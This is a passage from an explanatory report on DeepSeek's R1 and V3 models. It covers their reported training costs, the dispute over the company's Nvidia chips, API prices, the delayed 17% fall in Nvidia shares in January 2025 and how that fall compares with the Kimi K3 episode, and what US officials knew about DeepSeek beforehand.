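The total matches the $294,000 that newspapers reported. By that figure, Epoch AI's dollar estimate was about three times too high, although its guess that the RL could have taken seven or eight days was very close to R1-Zero's 198 hours. Nobody outside DeepSeek has audited its numbers, but if they are right, they also weaken the suspicion that the company was hiding a huge amount of computing, since 512 chips would be a small part of any fleet attributed to it.

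Scientific American pointed out that the $294,000 comes on top of the cost of V3. Together they come to about $5.9 million. That total still excludes the unsuccessful experiments and a trial on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on an older Nvidia chip, the A100.

The press also misreported what this figure covered. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, a Reuters story, said DeepSeek had trained R1 for a total of 80 hours on 512 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost only about $82,000. The story left out R1-Zero, which accounted for most of the cost.

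### How many chips DeepSeek has

The dispute over DeepSeek's total spending is mostly about its chips. At the end of January 2025, Patel and colleagues, writing for an outside firm, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips. They estimated total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. Allen described the firm's sources as anonymous people in the industry.

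Hopper is a family of chips that differ in legal status. The H100 is the full version, and the United States has never allowed its sale to China. Nvidia made the H800 and the H20 to stay within American export rules. People soon confused the versions. Stratechery reported that Alexandr Wang, who ran the American company Scale AI, had said that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, and guessed that he had misread a November 2024 post in which Patel gave the number of Hopper chips. Amodei admitted to making the same mistake in interviews. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had only about 10,000 H100s.

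Even that would be serious, because any H100 in China must have got there in breach of American rules. Allen noted that DeepSeek would therefore have a reason to lie about them. He also reported, citing industry sources, that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. This makes the allegation believable, but it isn't evidence about DeepSeek in particular.

In April 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives alleged that DeepSeek was using tens of thousands of chips that American rules then barred from export to China without a licence. The committee took its count of at least 60,000 Nvidia chips from SemiAnalysis, so it isn't independent support for that firm's estimate. Some of the restricted chips may also have been legal when they were bought. DeepSeek could have bought H800s legally until October 2023, and High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s date from before the controls.

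American officials went further in June 2025, telling Reuters, according to CTV News, that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek gave its most detailed response with its September 2025 figures, acknowledging for the first time that it owned A100s but repeating that it had trained R1 on H800s. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that Nvidia confirmed these H800s had been delivered before the restrictions took effect.

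| Claim | Who makes it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s | DeepSeek | The arithmetic fits and so does the design; no outside audit |
| DeepSeek owns A100s | DeepSeek | Its own admission |
| DeepSeek has access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H100s | Patel and colleagues | An outside estimate |
| DeepSeek has "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the controls | Unnamed American officials | Their word; Nvidia disputes it |

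The best evidence for DeepSeek's account of V3 is the engineering. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 for communication between chips, and had to program them in a very low-level language. Stratechery argued that nobody would go to this trouble with H100s, whose connections are faster. Allen found this persuasive but cautioned that it shows only that DeepSeek has many H800s and could have trained V3 on them. It doesn't rule out that the company also has H100s.

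Even if DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, the final run could still have been cheap. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would be about 4% of that fleet. If all 50,000 were as fast as an H800, together they could have finished the run in under three days. Most of the chips would have been busy with experiments, answering users' questions and High-Flyer's trading. If DeepSeek does have 10,000 H800s, renting that many for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $175 million, more than thirty times the $5.6 million reported for the final run.

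A count of chips would also leave out any training data DeepSeek got from other companies' models. Patel and colleagues thought some of its data came from OpenAI's models, and Stratechery said it would be odd if DeepSeek had not used distillation from American models. If they were right, DeepSeek saved some of the cost of producing good examples. Neither offered proof, and Amodei took no position.

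### Was the low cost a break with the trend?

Amodei argued that V3's cost was about what anyone following the industry should have expected. The cost of training a model of a given ability falls every year as methods and chips improve, and he guessed that it was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, so an equally good model should by then have cost three to four times less. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by an amount equivalent to another factor of two in cost, so a model that cost eight times less than Sonnet would be on trend.

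Eight times $5.576 million is about $45 million. If Sonnet cost less than that, V3 was no cheaper than the trend predicted. Amodei's "a few $10M's" probably means less than $45 million, so his argument holds on his own terms. But it depends heavily on the factor of two. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, the threshold falls to about $22 million, and V3 probably beat the trend. In DeepSeek's published tests, the two models scored close together, with V3 ahead on competition programming and slightly behind on software engineering. Amodei relied on his company's experience that Sonnet was much better at real programming work. He also had an interest in the answer, since he headed a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls in the same essay.

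Others who were not selling a model reached similar conclusions. Patel and colleagues also cited a fourfold yearly improvement and noted that OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model V3 was usually compared with, dated from May 2024. Allen thought DeepSeek's January 2025 models matched the best American ones of the previous summer. Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek's methods were about six months behind those of the leading American laboratories in efficiency.

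To someone with only public information, though, V3 did look like a break from the trend. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by a Bank of Italy economist, lists the estimates then in wide use, from Stanford University's AI Index. They put the computing cost of GPT-4 at about $79 million and that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at about $170 million. V3 performed better than the Llama model, which Meta had released only five months earlier, and cost a thirtieth as much. At Amodei's rate, the cost should fall by less than half in five months, so V3 was far ahead of the trend. It was close to the trend when compared with GPT-4, which was 21 months older. The rate implies an elevenfold fall over that period, and the actual ratio was about fourteen.

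Part of the shock in January came from American secrecy about what training cost. The people best placed to see that V3 was close to the trend worked in American laboratories, which kept their costs and many of their methods private. Amodei wrote that V3 "should have made people take notice a month ago (we certainly did)". Allen believed that American firms already knew some of DeepSeek's efficiency improvements but had never disclosed them, so the public took those for new inventions too. Even Stratechery, which had followed DeepSeek's work closely, called the low costs "a big surprise", though a plausible one.

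Amodei granted that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected fall in cost, which had never happened before. He also thought R1 much less interesting than V3, because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that a small amount of spending still produced large gains. The $294,000 figure later supported his point about cost. He said less about the method, and a commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a copy of his essay on the forum LessWrong, asked whether he was playing down R1-Zero on purpose.

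### The price of using R1

People also confused what DeepSeek had spent on training with what it charged customers. Companies that build products on a language model usually pay per token, for the text they send and the text they get back. Taboga compares the prices at R1's release, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | $15.00 | $60.00 |
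| OpenAI GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10.00 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3.00 | $15.00 |

OpenAI charged $60 for the output of the full o1 as well, so R1 was about 27 times cheaper. Customers could check this price gap themselves, unlike the training cost, but it doesn't mean R1 was 27 times cheaper to run. Epoch AI and Xu both guessed that most of the gap came from OpenAI's profit margin, with DeepSeek charging little more than its own costs. Patel and colleagues believed DeepSeek was making no money on R1 and wanted market share. Nobody outside the two companies knows their costs.

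R1's open weights put some limit on how misleading DeepSeek's price could be. Any company could rent chips, run R1 and sell access, so the price would tend towards the cost of the chips even if DeepSeek stopped subsidising it. DeepSeek had charged only $1.10 per million output tokens for V3 before discounts. V3 and R1 have the same architecture, so charging twice as much for R1 doesn't look like a desperate attempt to win customers, although long chains of thought make each token more expensive to produce.

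Patel and colleagues pointed out that a month before R1, Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini Flash 2.0 Thinking, that was considerably cheaper to use and could handle much longer texts. It got almost no attention compared with R1, though it beat R1 on the three benchmarks that Google reported. Three benchmarks are too few to settle which model was better.

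## Why share prices moved a week late

Nvidia's shares rose in the week that DeepSeek released R1. They closed at $137.71 on Friday 17 January 2025, the last trading day before the release, and at $147.22 the following Thursday, according to StatMuse, a data website. That rise gave no sign that R1 mattered. By Monday 27 January, two trading days later, the price had fallen to $118.42.

The cheap training run, the open weights and R1's low price were all public by that Thursday. Either most investors had not taken them in, or something happened over the weekend that changed what they meant.

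### What the prices did

New York's exchanges closed on Monday 20 January for a public holiday, so investors could first react to R1 on the Tuesday.

| Date | What had happened | Nvidia's close | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 | $139.93 | |
| 27 December | First full trading day after V3 | $137.01 | −2.1% |
| 17 January 2025 | Last close before R1 | $137.71 | +3.1% |
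| 21 January | First trading day after R1 | $140.83 | +2.3% |
| 22 January | Day after the Stargate announcement | $147.07 | +4.4% |
| 23 January | | $147.22 | +0.1% |
| 24 January | | $142.62 | −3.1% |
| 27 January | DeepSeek's app is first in the US App Store | $118.42 | −17.0% |
| 28 January | | $128.99 | +8.9% |
| 3 February | | $116.66 | −2.8% |

Markets barely reacted to V3. Nvidia's shares fell 2.1% the day after the model's release, but they moved by an average of 2.6% a day, up or down, between then and 24 January. A month after DeepSeek published V3's training cost, Nvidia was worth 1.9% more than on the day of publication.

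Nvidia's shares opened at $124.80 on Monday 27 January, 12.5% below Friday's close. About three quarters of the day's loss happened before regular trading began, which suggests many investors made up their minds over the weekend or early on Monday morning. Investors traded 819 million Nvidia shares that day, three and a half times as many as on Friday.

The fall centred on companies that supply AI developers. According to Taboga, the SOX, an index of semiconductor companies, lost 9.1%, while the S&P 500, which covers large American companies, lost 1.5%. Sherwood News' *One year after the DeepSeek freak, the AI industry has adjusted* put the chip company Broadcom's fall at 17%. Power companies such as Vistra and Constellation Energy, which had benefited from data centre construction, also fell that day, according to The Washington Post's *Nvidia’s rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded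 a year later*. But the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies rose about 0.7%, based on closing figures in The Asia Business Daily's *Shock in the U.S. Stock Market Over China's Low-Cost, High-Quality AI Development*.

A fall in the whole market can't explain much of Nvidia's loss. Even if Nvidia normally moved twice as far as the S&P 500, the index's fall would account for only 3 of the 17 percentage points Nvidia lost. More than one percentage point of the index's fall also came from Nvidia itself, which was worth about $3.5 trillion on the Friday, out of roughly $50 trillion for the S&P 500.

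Zhao (2025), in the preliminary working paper *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, made a more careful adjustment by estimating abnormal returns for a group of companies. An abnormal return is the part of a share's return that its usual relationship with the market, and with small and cheap companies, doesn't explain. American AI providers and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6% from 21 to 28 January. This is a much smaller fall than Nvidia's 17%, partly because the period includes Nvidia's gains in the release week and its rebound on the 28th, and partly because the group contains companies that had much less to lose.

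### What else was happening

Share prices from the release week are hard to interpret mainly because of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to spend $500 billion on AI data centres in the United States over four years. President Trump announced it on 21 January, and Nvidia's shares rose 4.4% the next day. The plan implied large orders for chips, so the news may have hidden a small negative reaction to R1.

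The Stargate plan probably also made the DeepSeek story more shocking once people noticed it. The New York Sun's *China’s Bargain-Basement DeepSeek Deep Sixes Artificial Intelligence Stocks on Wall Street* set the "piddling" $6 million attributed to DeepSeek against Stargate's $500 billion. The comparison was easy to remember but unfair, since the $6 million was for a single training run and the $500 billion was for a national building programme.

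It was also earnings season, and the Federal Reserve was due to announce its interest rate decision on 29 January. Both could have made investors nervous, but neither is an obvious reason to sell Nvidia, Broadcom and a power company on the same morning while the Dow rose.

Trump was inaugurated on the day R1 was released, and investors were talking a lot about tariffs. Zhao checked whether these explained another result, that companies which had often mentioned generative AI to investors did about 1.2 percentage points better than the rest over the same period. Sorting companies by how often they mentioned tariffs or the election produced no such gap. This makes it less likely that politics drove the results, although the test covered companies that use AI rather than those that sell the chips.

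Some investors were also uneasy about high share prices before DeepSeek came along. *After pouring billions into AI, venture capital faces a reckoning with DeepSeek* (Schwartz and Garfinkle, 2025) quotes Rob Biederman of the investment firm Asymmetric Capital Partners as saying that most American technology companies had raised too much money "even unrelated to DeepSeek". Investors who felt this way may have sold partly because R1 prompted them to act on doubts they already had.

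### When only some investors notice

In the simplest theory of stock markets, a price reflects public information as soon as it is public. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003), in *Limited Attention, Information Disclosure, and Financial Reporting*, worked out what happens when some investors miss it. Those who have noticed the news value the share at a new level, while everyone else carries on valuing it at the old one. In the simplest case the price is the average of the two valuations, weighted by the share of investors who have noticed:

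$$P = (1 - f)\,V_{\text{old}} + f\,V_{\text{new}}$$

Here f is the fraction of investors who have noticed, counting each by the money they are prepared to bet. Suppose that the news about DeepSeek justified a 17% fall in Nvidia's shares, starting from the close on 24 January:

| Investors who have noticed | Fall in price | Nvidia's price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $142.62 |
| 5% | 0.85% | $141.41 |
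| 20% | 3.4% | $137.77 |
| 50% | 8.5% | $130.50 |
| All | 17% | $118.37 |

If 5% of investors notice, the price falls by less than 1%. Nvidia's shares moved by more than that on 15 of the 18 trading days from 27 December to 24 January, so nobody could have picked out the effect from the price. A few well-informed investors could have read the V3 report in December, understood it and sold without visibly changing the price chart.

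In the model, the well-informed 5% stop selling before the price is right because betting more means taking more risk. Nvidia's prices that month illustrate the risk. Someone who read the V3 report on the day it came out could have sold Nvidia short at $139.93, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Before the cost of borrowing the shares, this investor would have been down 6.8% by 6 January and still down 5.2% on 23 January. The bet would have shown a gain of 15% on 27 January, but only for someone who had held on for a month without knowing when the other investors would notice.

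Nvidia fell 3.1% on Friday 24 January, about a sixth of its total fall from Thursday's close to Monday's. If DeepSeek caused all of Friday's fall, then on the model's assumptions, investors with about a sixth of the money had noticed by then. This is speculative, because Nvidia often fell 3% for other reasons.

The model divides investors into those who have noticed and those who haven't. Some surely read about V3 and thought it unimportant or untrue, but they can't be distinguished by the price alone from investors who never heard of it. The variable f counts everyone who has changed their valuation, for whatever reason.

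### The EntreMed case

A case from 1998 shows how far a price can move when people pay attention to old news. *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (Huberman and Regev, 2001) studies EntreMed, a small American biotechnology company with rights to a possible cancer treatment that had shrunk tumours in mice. Nature published the research in November 1997, and newspapers covered it, including the New York Times on an inside page. EntreMed's shares rose by more than a quarter, to about $15, but were back at about $12 by the following spring.

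On Sunday 3 May 1998, the New York Times ran a front-page story about the research. EntreMed's shares had closed at $12.06 on Friday. They opened at $85 on Monday, closed that day at about $52, and stayed above $30 for the next three weeks. Shares of other biotechnology companies rose too. Huberman and Regev argued that the story contained no important new facts. The main change was where the news appeared in the paper.

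As with EntreMed, the information about DeepSeek came out first in a technical document, any early reaction faded, and prices moved sharply on a Monday after a weekend of publicity. But EntreMed was a tiny company that few analysts followed, while Nvidia was one of the most valuable in the world, and large investment firms employed people to study it full time. Inattention seems much less plausible for Nvidia, unless those people were mostly studying its customers, factories and results rather than papers from a laboratory in Hangzhou.

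The DeepSeek weekend also brought some real news, as the front page of May 1998 mostly did not.

### How the news spread

The financial press covered DeepSeek during the release week. On 28 January, Fortune editor Andrew Nusca (2025) wrote that the magazine had written about the company the week before and also in its AI newsletter. Zhao found that American Google searches for "DeepSeek" jumped on the day of R1's release, then climbed steadily to a peak on 28 January.

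Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, assembled 17 groups of people on Bluesky, a social network similar to X, and counted their posts that mentioned DeepSeek by name from 1 January to 1 March 2025. Six groups had an interest in AI (including artists who oppose it), and the other eleven consisted of people in academic fields such as economics, political science and marine biology.

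Shortly after 20 January, posting rose slightly in the four groups closest to AI work (AI research, general AI, computer science and engineering). The other groups stayed mostly flat until 27 January, when they all reacted at nearly the same time. In almost every group with enough data, the number of active posters peaked between 1.3 and 1.6 days after the start of the 27th, which matches the timing of the peak in Google searches.

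| Group | Users who posted about DeepSeek, 1 January to 1 March |
|---|---|
| General AI | 21.1% |
| AI research | 10.7% |
| Computer science | 9.7% |
| Engineering | 7.3% |
| Economics | 5.1% |
| Political science | 4.0% |
| Marine biology | 0.4% |

Huynh and colleagues also tried to separate people who reacted to outside news from people who picked up the subject from accounts they followed. They measured how often users who followed nobody active on the subject began posting about it. On 27 January this rate was about 19 times its usual level among AI researchers and about 342 times among economists. The jump was probably smaller among AI researchers because they were already talking about DeepSeek.

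The spread of a subject within a group can be measured by a reproduction number, as epidemiologists do for diseases. This is the average number of other people each new poster prompts to start posting. Above 1, the subject can spread by itself. The estimate was 1.37 for AI researchers and only 1.03 for economists, who seem to have learned about DeepSeek mostly from the news, not from each other.

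This pattern fits limited attention well, since specialists reacted first and the wider public reacted all at once a week later. There are three reasons for caution. Huynh and colleagues modelled each group separately, so an economist who heard about R1 from a computer scientist counts as having heard from outside the group. They also chose 27 January as the event date because of the app ranking, the share fall and the press coverage. This choice affects their estimates of the reaction, but not the flat line before it. Finally, their data cover Bluesky users rather than investors, and a fund manager with a technical adviser may have known about R1 long before the average economist on a social network.

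Publicity over the weekend helped trigger the sell-off. On Saturday 25 January Jeffrey Emanuel, a software developer and former hedge-fund analyst, published a long essay, *The Short Case for Nvidia Stock*, in which he used DeepSeek's reports to argue that Nvidia was overpriced. On Sunday the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on X, after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Meanwhile, DeepSeek's app was climbing to first place in the App Store. Bloomberg reported a sell-off before the New York market opened on Monday.

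These events came within two days of each other and reinforced each other, so it is impossible to say which mattered most. The app ranking is the most likely trigger for people outside the industry, because it was simple, public and easy to check on any iPhone. According to S&P Global, V3 had a "delayed but market-altering response", and investors became aware of its efficiency only because of R1 and the app's popularity.

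*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists R1 twice among its AI releases, once for its release on 20 January and once for its "market recognition" on 27 January. Across 29 releases by American laboratories and DeepSeek, the study finds that the shares most exposed to AI usually did better than the least exposed in the days around a release. Investors therefore had some reason not to expect R1 to hurt AI shares.

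### The paper that nobody traded on

On the day DeepSeek released R1, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi k1.5* (2025), claimed that the model matched o1 on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on AIME 2024 and 96.2% on MATH-500, compared with R1's 79.8% and 97.3%. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot used RL with checkable answers, without tree search or scoring each reasoning step.

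So two Chinese companies had reached o1's level in mathematics with similar methods on the same day. This suggested that the method was easy to find and that DeepSeek's success wasn't a fluke, which might seem more alarming for American companies than R1 alone. Yet k1.5 hardly featured in the reaction of 27 January.

Moonshot kept k1.5's weights private. It also had no equivalent of DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure to attract journalists, and no app at the top of the American chart. If capability alone had frightened investors, k1.5 should have frightened them more. The comparison is imperfect, because R1 came out the same day and took the headlines, and R1 itself had no visible effect on prices for most of that week. Still, it suggests that a technical report describing a strong Chinese model was not enough to move the market in January 2025.

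### Could investors have been right to wait?

Investors may have known about DeepSeek's claims, sensibly waited for evidence, and had it by 27 January. Taboga leans toward this explanation, describing the reaction as delayed until adoption data and outside analyses had circulated.

Investors had some reason to wait, because DeepSeek's claims were unverified when it made them and companies often exaggerate. Outsiders ran R1 for themselves during the week, and a small replication of R1-Zero from Berkeley is dated Friday 24 January. In December, V3 had looked like a cheap copy of GPT-4o, but R1 showed in January that the same low-cost base could support a model close to o1.

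That explains the wait from 26 December to 20 January better than it explains the following week. Nvidia's shares rose until Thursday, then fell 12.5% between Friday's close and Monday's open. If investors had been checking R1 as the evidence came in, the shares should have fallen gradually over several days, although Stargate may have hidden such a decline.

The facts that were new on Monday don't fit the size and shape of the fall very well either. R1's price had been public for a week. American rivals did respond on price, but the shares had already fallen by early February, when *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* reported that OpenAI had cut its prices twice in recent days.

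The app ranking was new. It showed that ordinary Americans would use a Chinese chatbot, which was bad news for OpenAI but not obviously for Nvidia, because people who use more AI need more chips to run it. Nvidia would be hurt only indirectly, if DeepSeek took so much revenue from the American laboratories that they could no longer afford its chips. Umesh Padval, of the investment firm Thomvest Ventures, did warn in Schwartz and Garfinkle's article that companies like OpenAI, which depended on consumers, might come under pressure. But if investors had mainly feared for OpenAI, shares in Microsoft, its biggest backer, should have fallen more than Nvidia's, and they fell only 2.1%.

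DeepSeek's low reported training cost frightened investors. Schwartz and Garfinkle, who interviewed several of them on 28 January, wrote that the big surprise was "not its performance, but its reported cost". DeepSeek had reported that cost on 26 December, and the evidence for it was no better on 27 January because nobody had audited the training run in between. The New York Sun pointed out on 27 January that the figure came from the December report. Jenny Xiao, an investor who had worked at OpenAI, told Schwartz and Garfinkle that she found the figure potentially believable after reviewing the technical reports, which anyone could have done in December.

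A better argument that the delay was rational is that investors need to judge how other investors will react to DeepSeek's claims, as well as whether the claims are true. Someone who believed in December that Nvidia was overpriced had little reason to sell while others were still buying. Once the app was first in the App Store and the story was widely reported, each investor knew that the others had seen it too and had reason to sell before they did. Sensible investors could therefore cause a sudden fall without learning any new fact about AI. This explanation still depends on most of the market not having noticed, or not having cared, until then.

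Investors reacted late, but they had a fairly clear idea of who would win and lose. According to Taboga, Amazon rose 0.2%, Meta 1.9% and the Chinese company Alibaba 2.9% while Nvidia fell 17%. Companies that buy AI chips or build on AI models stood to gain if AI became cheaper. In the wider market, Zhao found that companies with a lot to gain from generative AI did better than others from 21 to 28 January, and estimates the difference at around $200 billion across 733 companies. Their shares also kept doing relatively well over the following month.

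### What happened with later Chinese models

If inattention caused the delay, investors should have reacted faster after January 2025, because they had learned to watch Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek released a preview of V4, its next major model, in April 2026. A Reuters story in the Deccan Herald called the market's reaction "subdued". On the Monday after the launch, share prices in South Korea and Taiwan, both large chip producers, reached new highs.

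Analysts gave Reuters several reasons. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that investors now expected new competitors and had built this into share prices. V4 was also a less impressive step. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, ranked V4 Pro among the leading open-weight models but not clearly ahead of them. In January 2025, by contrast, DeepSeek was relatively unknown, its model was unexpectedly strong, and American technology shares were very expensive.

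The idea that investors had stopped being surprised lasted less than three months. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that performed close to the best American systems, and this time share prices moved almost at once. In *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*, Liu (2026) reported fears in Silicon Valley that China had narrowed the gap to weeks rather than months.

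The table shows some results from Taboga's comparison of the two episodes. Price changes run from the close on the first day of each period to the close on the last.

| | R1, 24 to 27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15 to 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World semiconductor index | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| SOX | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
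| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | Not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | Not available | −35.1% |

The S&P 500 and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 each fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. In 2025, chipmakers had the worst losses. In 2026, the biggest losses in the table were at MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese laboratories that compete directly with Moonshot.

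Taboga attributes the difference to what investors could learn about costs from each release. R1 was about 27 times cheaper to use than OpenAI's o1-preview, its closest rival, and DeepSeek reported a very low training cost. If both figures were right, the world might need fewer chips than investors had assumed. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, about half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 used more tokens than most models to do the same work, so running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less than on Sol. Investors therefore learned little from K3 about how cheaply companies could build AI, though it added another strong competitor at roughly the existing price.

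This reading is sensible, but Taboga's table has no share prices for MiniMax or Zhipu in January 2025, so nobody can tell whether R1 would have hurt Chinese rivals as badly as K3 did. The drop in Nvidia's shares is also hard to reconcile with the claim that K3 did not affect demand for chips. Some of that drop may have had other causes, since semiconductor shares were already falling that month and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again.

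Taboga warns that the returns are "not estimates of causal effects". They are simple price changes, so they also include the effects of other events, such as the earnings season in each period. Those events could have pushed prices either way, so the returns could overstate or understate the models' effect. Taboga also chose the periods from market commentary and calls their exact boundaries "somewhat arbitrary". The choice changes the size of Nvidia's fall in January 2025, which was 19.6% measured from Thursday's close instead of Friday's, and 14.0% measured from the last close before R1's release.

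Investors took a week to react to R1 and about a day to react to K3. Two cases can't prove that they learned to pay attention. K3 may just have been easier to understand because people could compare it with R1, though that is also a form of learning. By 2026 a strong Chinese model was a familiar kind of event, and people already had a name for it, the "DeepSeek moment".

### Was the fall a mistake?

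Confino (2025), in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, reported on 28 January, within a day of the selloff, that financial firms expected the industry to recover. Nvidia's shares regained 44% of their loss that same day.

The recovery was less smooth than people later remembered. Sherwood News wrote that the Nasdaq 100 had erased its losses within days, which may be right for the index, but Nvidia closed on 3 February at $116.66, below its close on the day of the fall. Trump had announced new tariffs by then, so DeepSeek was not the only cause.

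Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later, according to Taboga. In January 2025, investors had feared that cheaper AI would need fewer chips. What followed looks more like the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal, because people would find more uses for them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, applied this argument to AI at the time of the crash. Taboga's data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many AI models, shows weekly use rising from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, so its growth partly reflects its own popularity.

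This is good evidence against the simplest version of the fear, but it doesn't show that cheap models caused the growth. Companies might have bought as many chips, or more, without DeepSeek. It also doesn't prove that selling was foolish, because share prices depend on what might happen. If investors thought there was a one-in-four chance that cheap training would wipe out two thirds of Nvidia's value, a fall of about 17% was reasonable, even though the bad outcome never happened.

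Sherwood News calculated that Nvidia's shares rose 60% in the year after the crash. If it measured from the low close on Monday 27 January, they gained about 33% from the previous Friday's price, which had supposedly ignored DeepSeek. On that evidence Friday's price was more accurate than Monday's, though one year of one company's shares is a small sample.

Nvidia's share prices before and after its 17% fall on 27 January are difficult to reconcile. If V3's cost justified the fall, the shares had been badly overpriced for the month since a public report gave the figure. Otherwise, the price on 27 January was wrong. Both prices could be right only if new information had emerged during that month, and most of what investors said had frightened them was a month old.

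## What governments knew and what reached their leaders

Most investors had nobody assigned to follow a laboratory in Hangzhou, but the American government has 18 intelligence agencies and organisations, and keeping up with China is a large part of their work. President Biden's White House had been watching DeepSeek for more than a year before R1, according to Ben Buchanan, who advised it on AI. Yet in the last week of January 2025 the new administration and several senior senators responded as if the company had appeared without warning.

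Whatever the agencies wrote about DeepSeek is still secret. Outsiders have to rely on what officials, executives and researchers said afterwards, and most of them had a reason to prefer one version of events.

### Who was watching in 2023 and 2024

In a March 2025 podcast interview, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (Klein, 2025), Buchanan dated the White House's interest in DeepSeek to about November 2023. This is believable because DeepSeek released its first model that month.

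Buchanan also had a reputation to protect. He helped put the export controls in place, and in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* he said he was proud that the administration had taken some of its biggest steps "before the whole world woke up". With that record, he would have found it awkward to admit that a Chinese laboratory had surprised him. But the claim is fairly modest, because a few advisers can watch a company for a year without expecting it to match OpenAI, and without the president ever hearing its name.

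Military staff also began downloading an earlier release of DeepSeek's code onto their workstations in the autumn of 2024, according to *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block*, a Bloomberg story in The Star. The Defense Department's security teams raised no concern because the connection to China wasn't clear to them. Bloomberg relied on one anonymous source, so the account may not be exact.

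The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article on a national security website, treats the downloads as a sign that some officials knew early on what DeepSeek could do. It also says Pentagon staff used the chatbot in the autumn, which Bloomberg did not report. Bloomberg's account seems to show a lack of awareness instead. A programmer who wants a good free coding model need not care who made it, and the people whose job was to care didn't know. DeepSeek made no secret of being Chinese, so a single web search would have shown them where the model came from.

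Anyone who searched would have found plenty about DeepSeek in English. In mid-2024, according to Institutional Investor, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that DeepSeek's second coding model had impressed much of the global tech community. On 27 November 2024, a week after the preview of R1, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published a profile that called DeepSeek "the quiet giant" leading China's AI race. ChinaTalk had also translated an interview in which Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

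Little of this seems to have reached the people who discuss AI policy professionally. Brian Chau, the founder of an AI start-up, tried to explain why in *Mr. DeepSeek Goes to Washington* (Chau, 2025), writing, "At no point in 2024 did I hear DeepSeek mentioned in Washington." He estimates that common knowledge among researchers and companies takes about two years to get there, which is longer than the DeepSeek news took.

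One person's conversations are weak evidence, and Chau would not have heard what staff discussed inside the White House. He was also arguing that Washington should spend more on science and think less about export controls. But his account is compatible with Buchanan's, because a few officials could have followed DeepSeek closely while the much larger group of congressional aides, lobbyists and think-tank researchers had never heard of it.

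### The change of administration

DeepSeek released R1 on the day Donald Trump became president. According to Geopolitechs, the release came at about noon in Beijing, which was 11 p.m. on Sunday in Washington, about thirteen hours before Biden left office.

| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday 19 January, about 11 p.m. | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| Monday 20 January, before dawn | Liang speaks at a meeting with Li Qiang, China's premier |
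| Monday 20 January, noon | Trump takes office |
| Friday 24 January | The US Navy forbids its staff to use DeepSeek |
| Monday 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall 17%; Trump talks of a "wake-up call" |
| Tuesday 28 January | The White House says the National Security Council is looking into DeepSeek; the Pentagon starts to block its website |

The two earlier releases that should have worried Washington most also came during the presidential transition. Fifteen days after the election, DeepSeek released a preview of R1, and it released V3 the day after Christmas. Officials who understood the company were leaving, and their replacements had no authority yet. Buchanan's successors may never have received a briefing on DeepSeek, or may have received one among hundreds and forgotten it.

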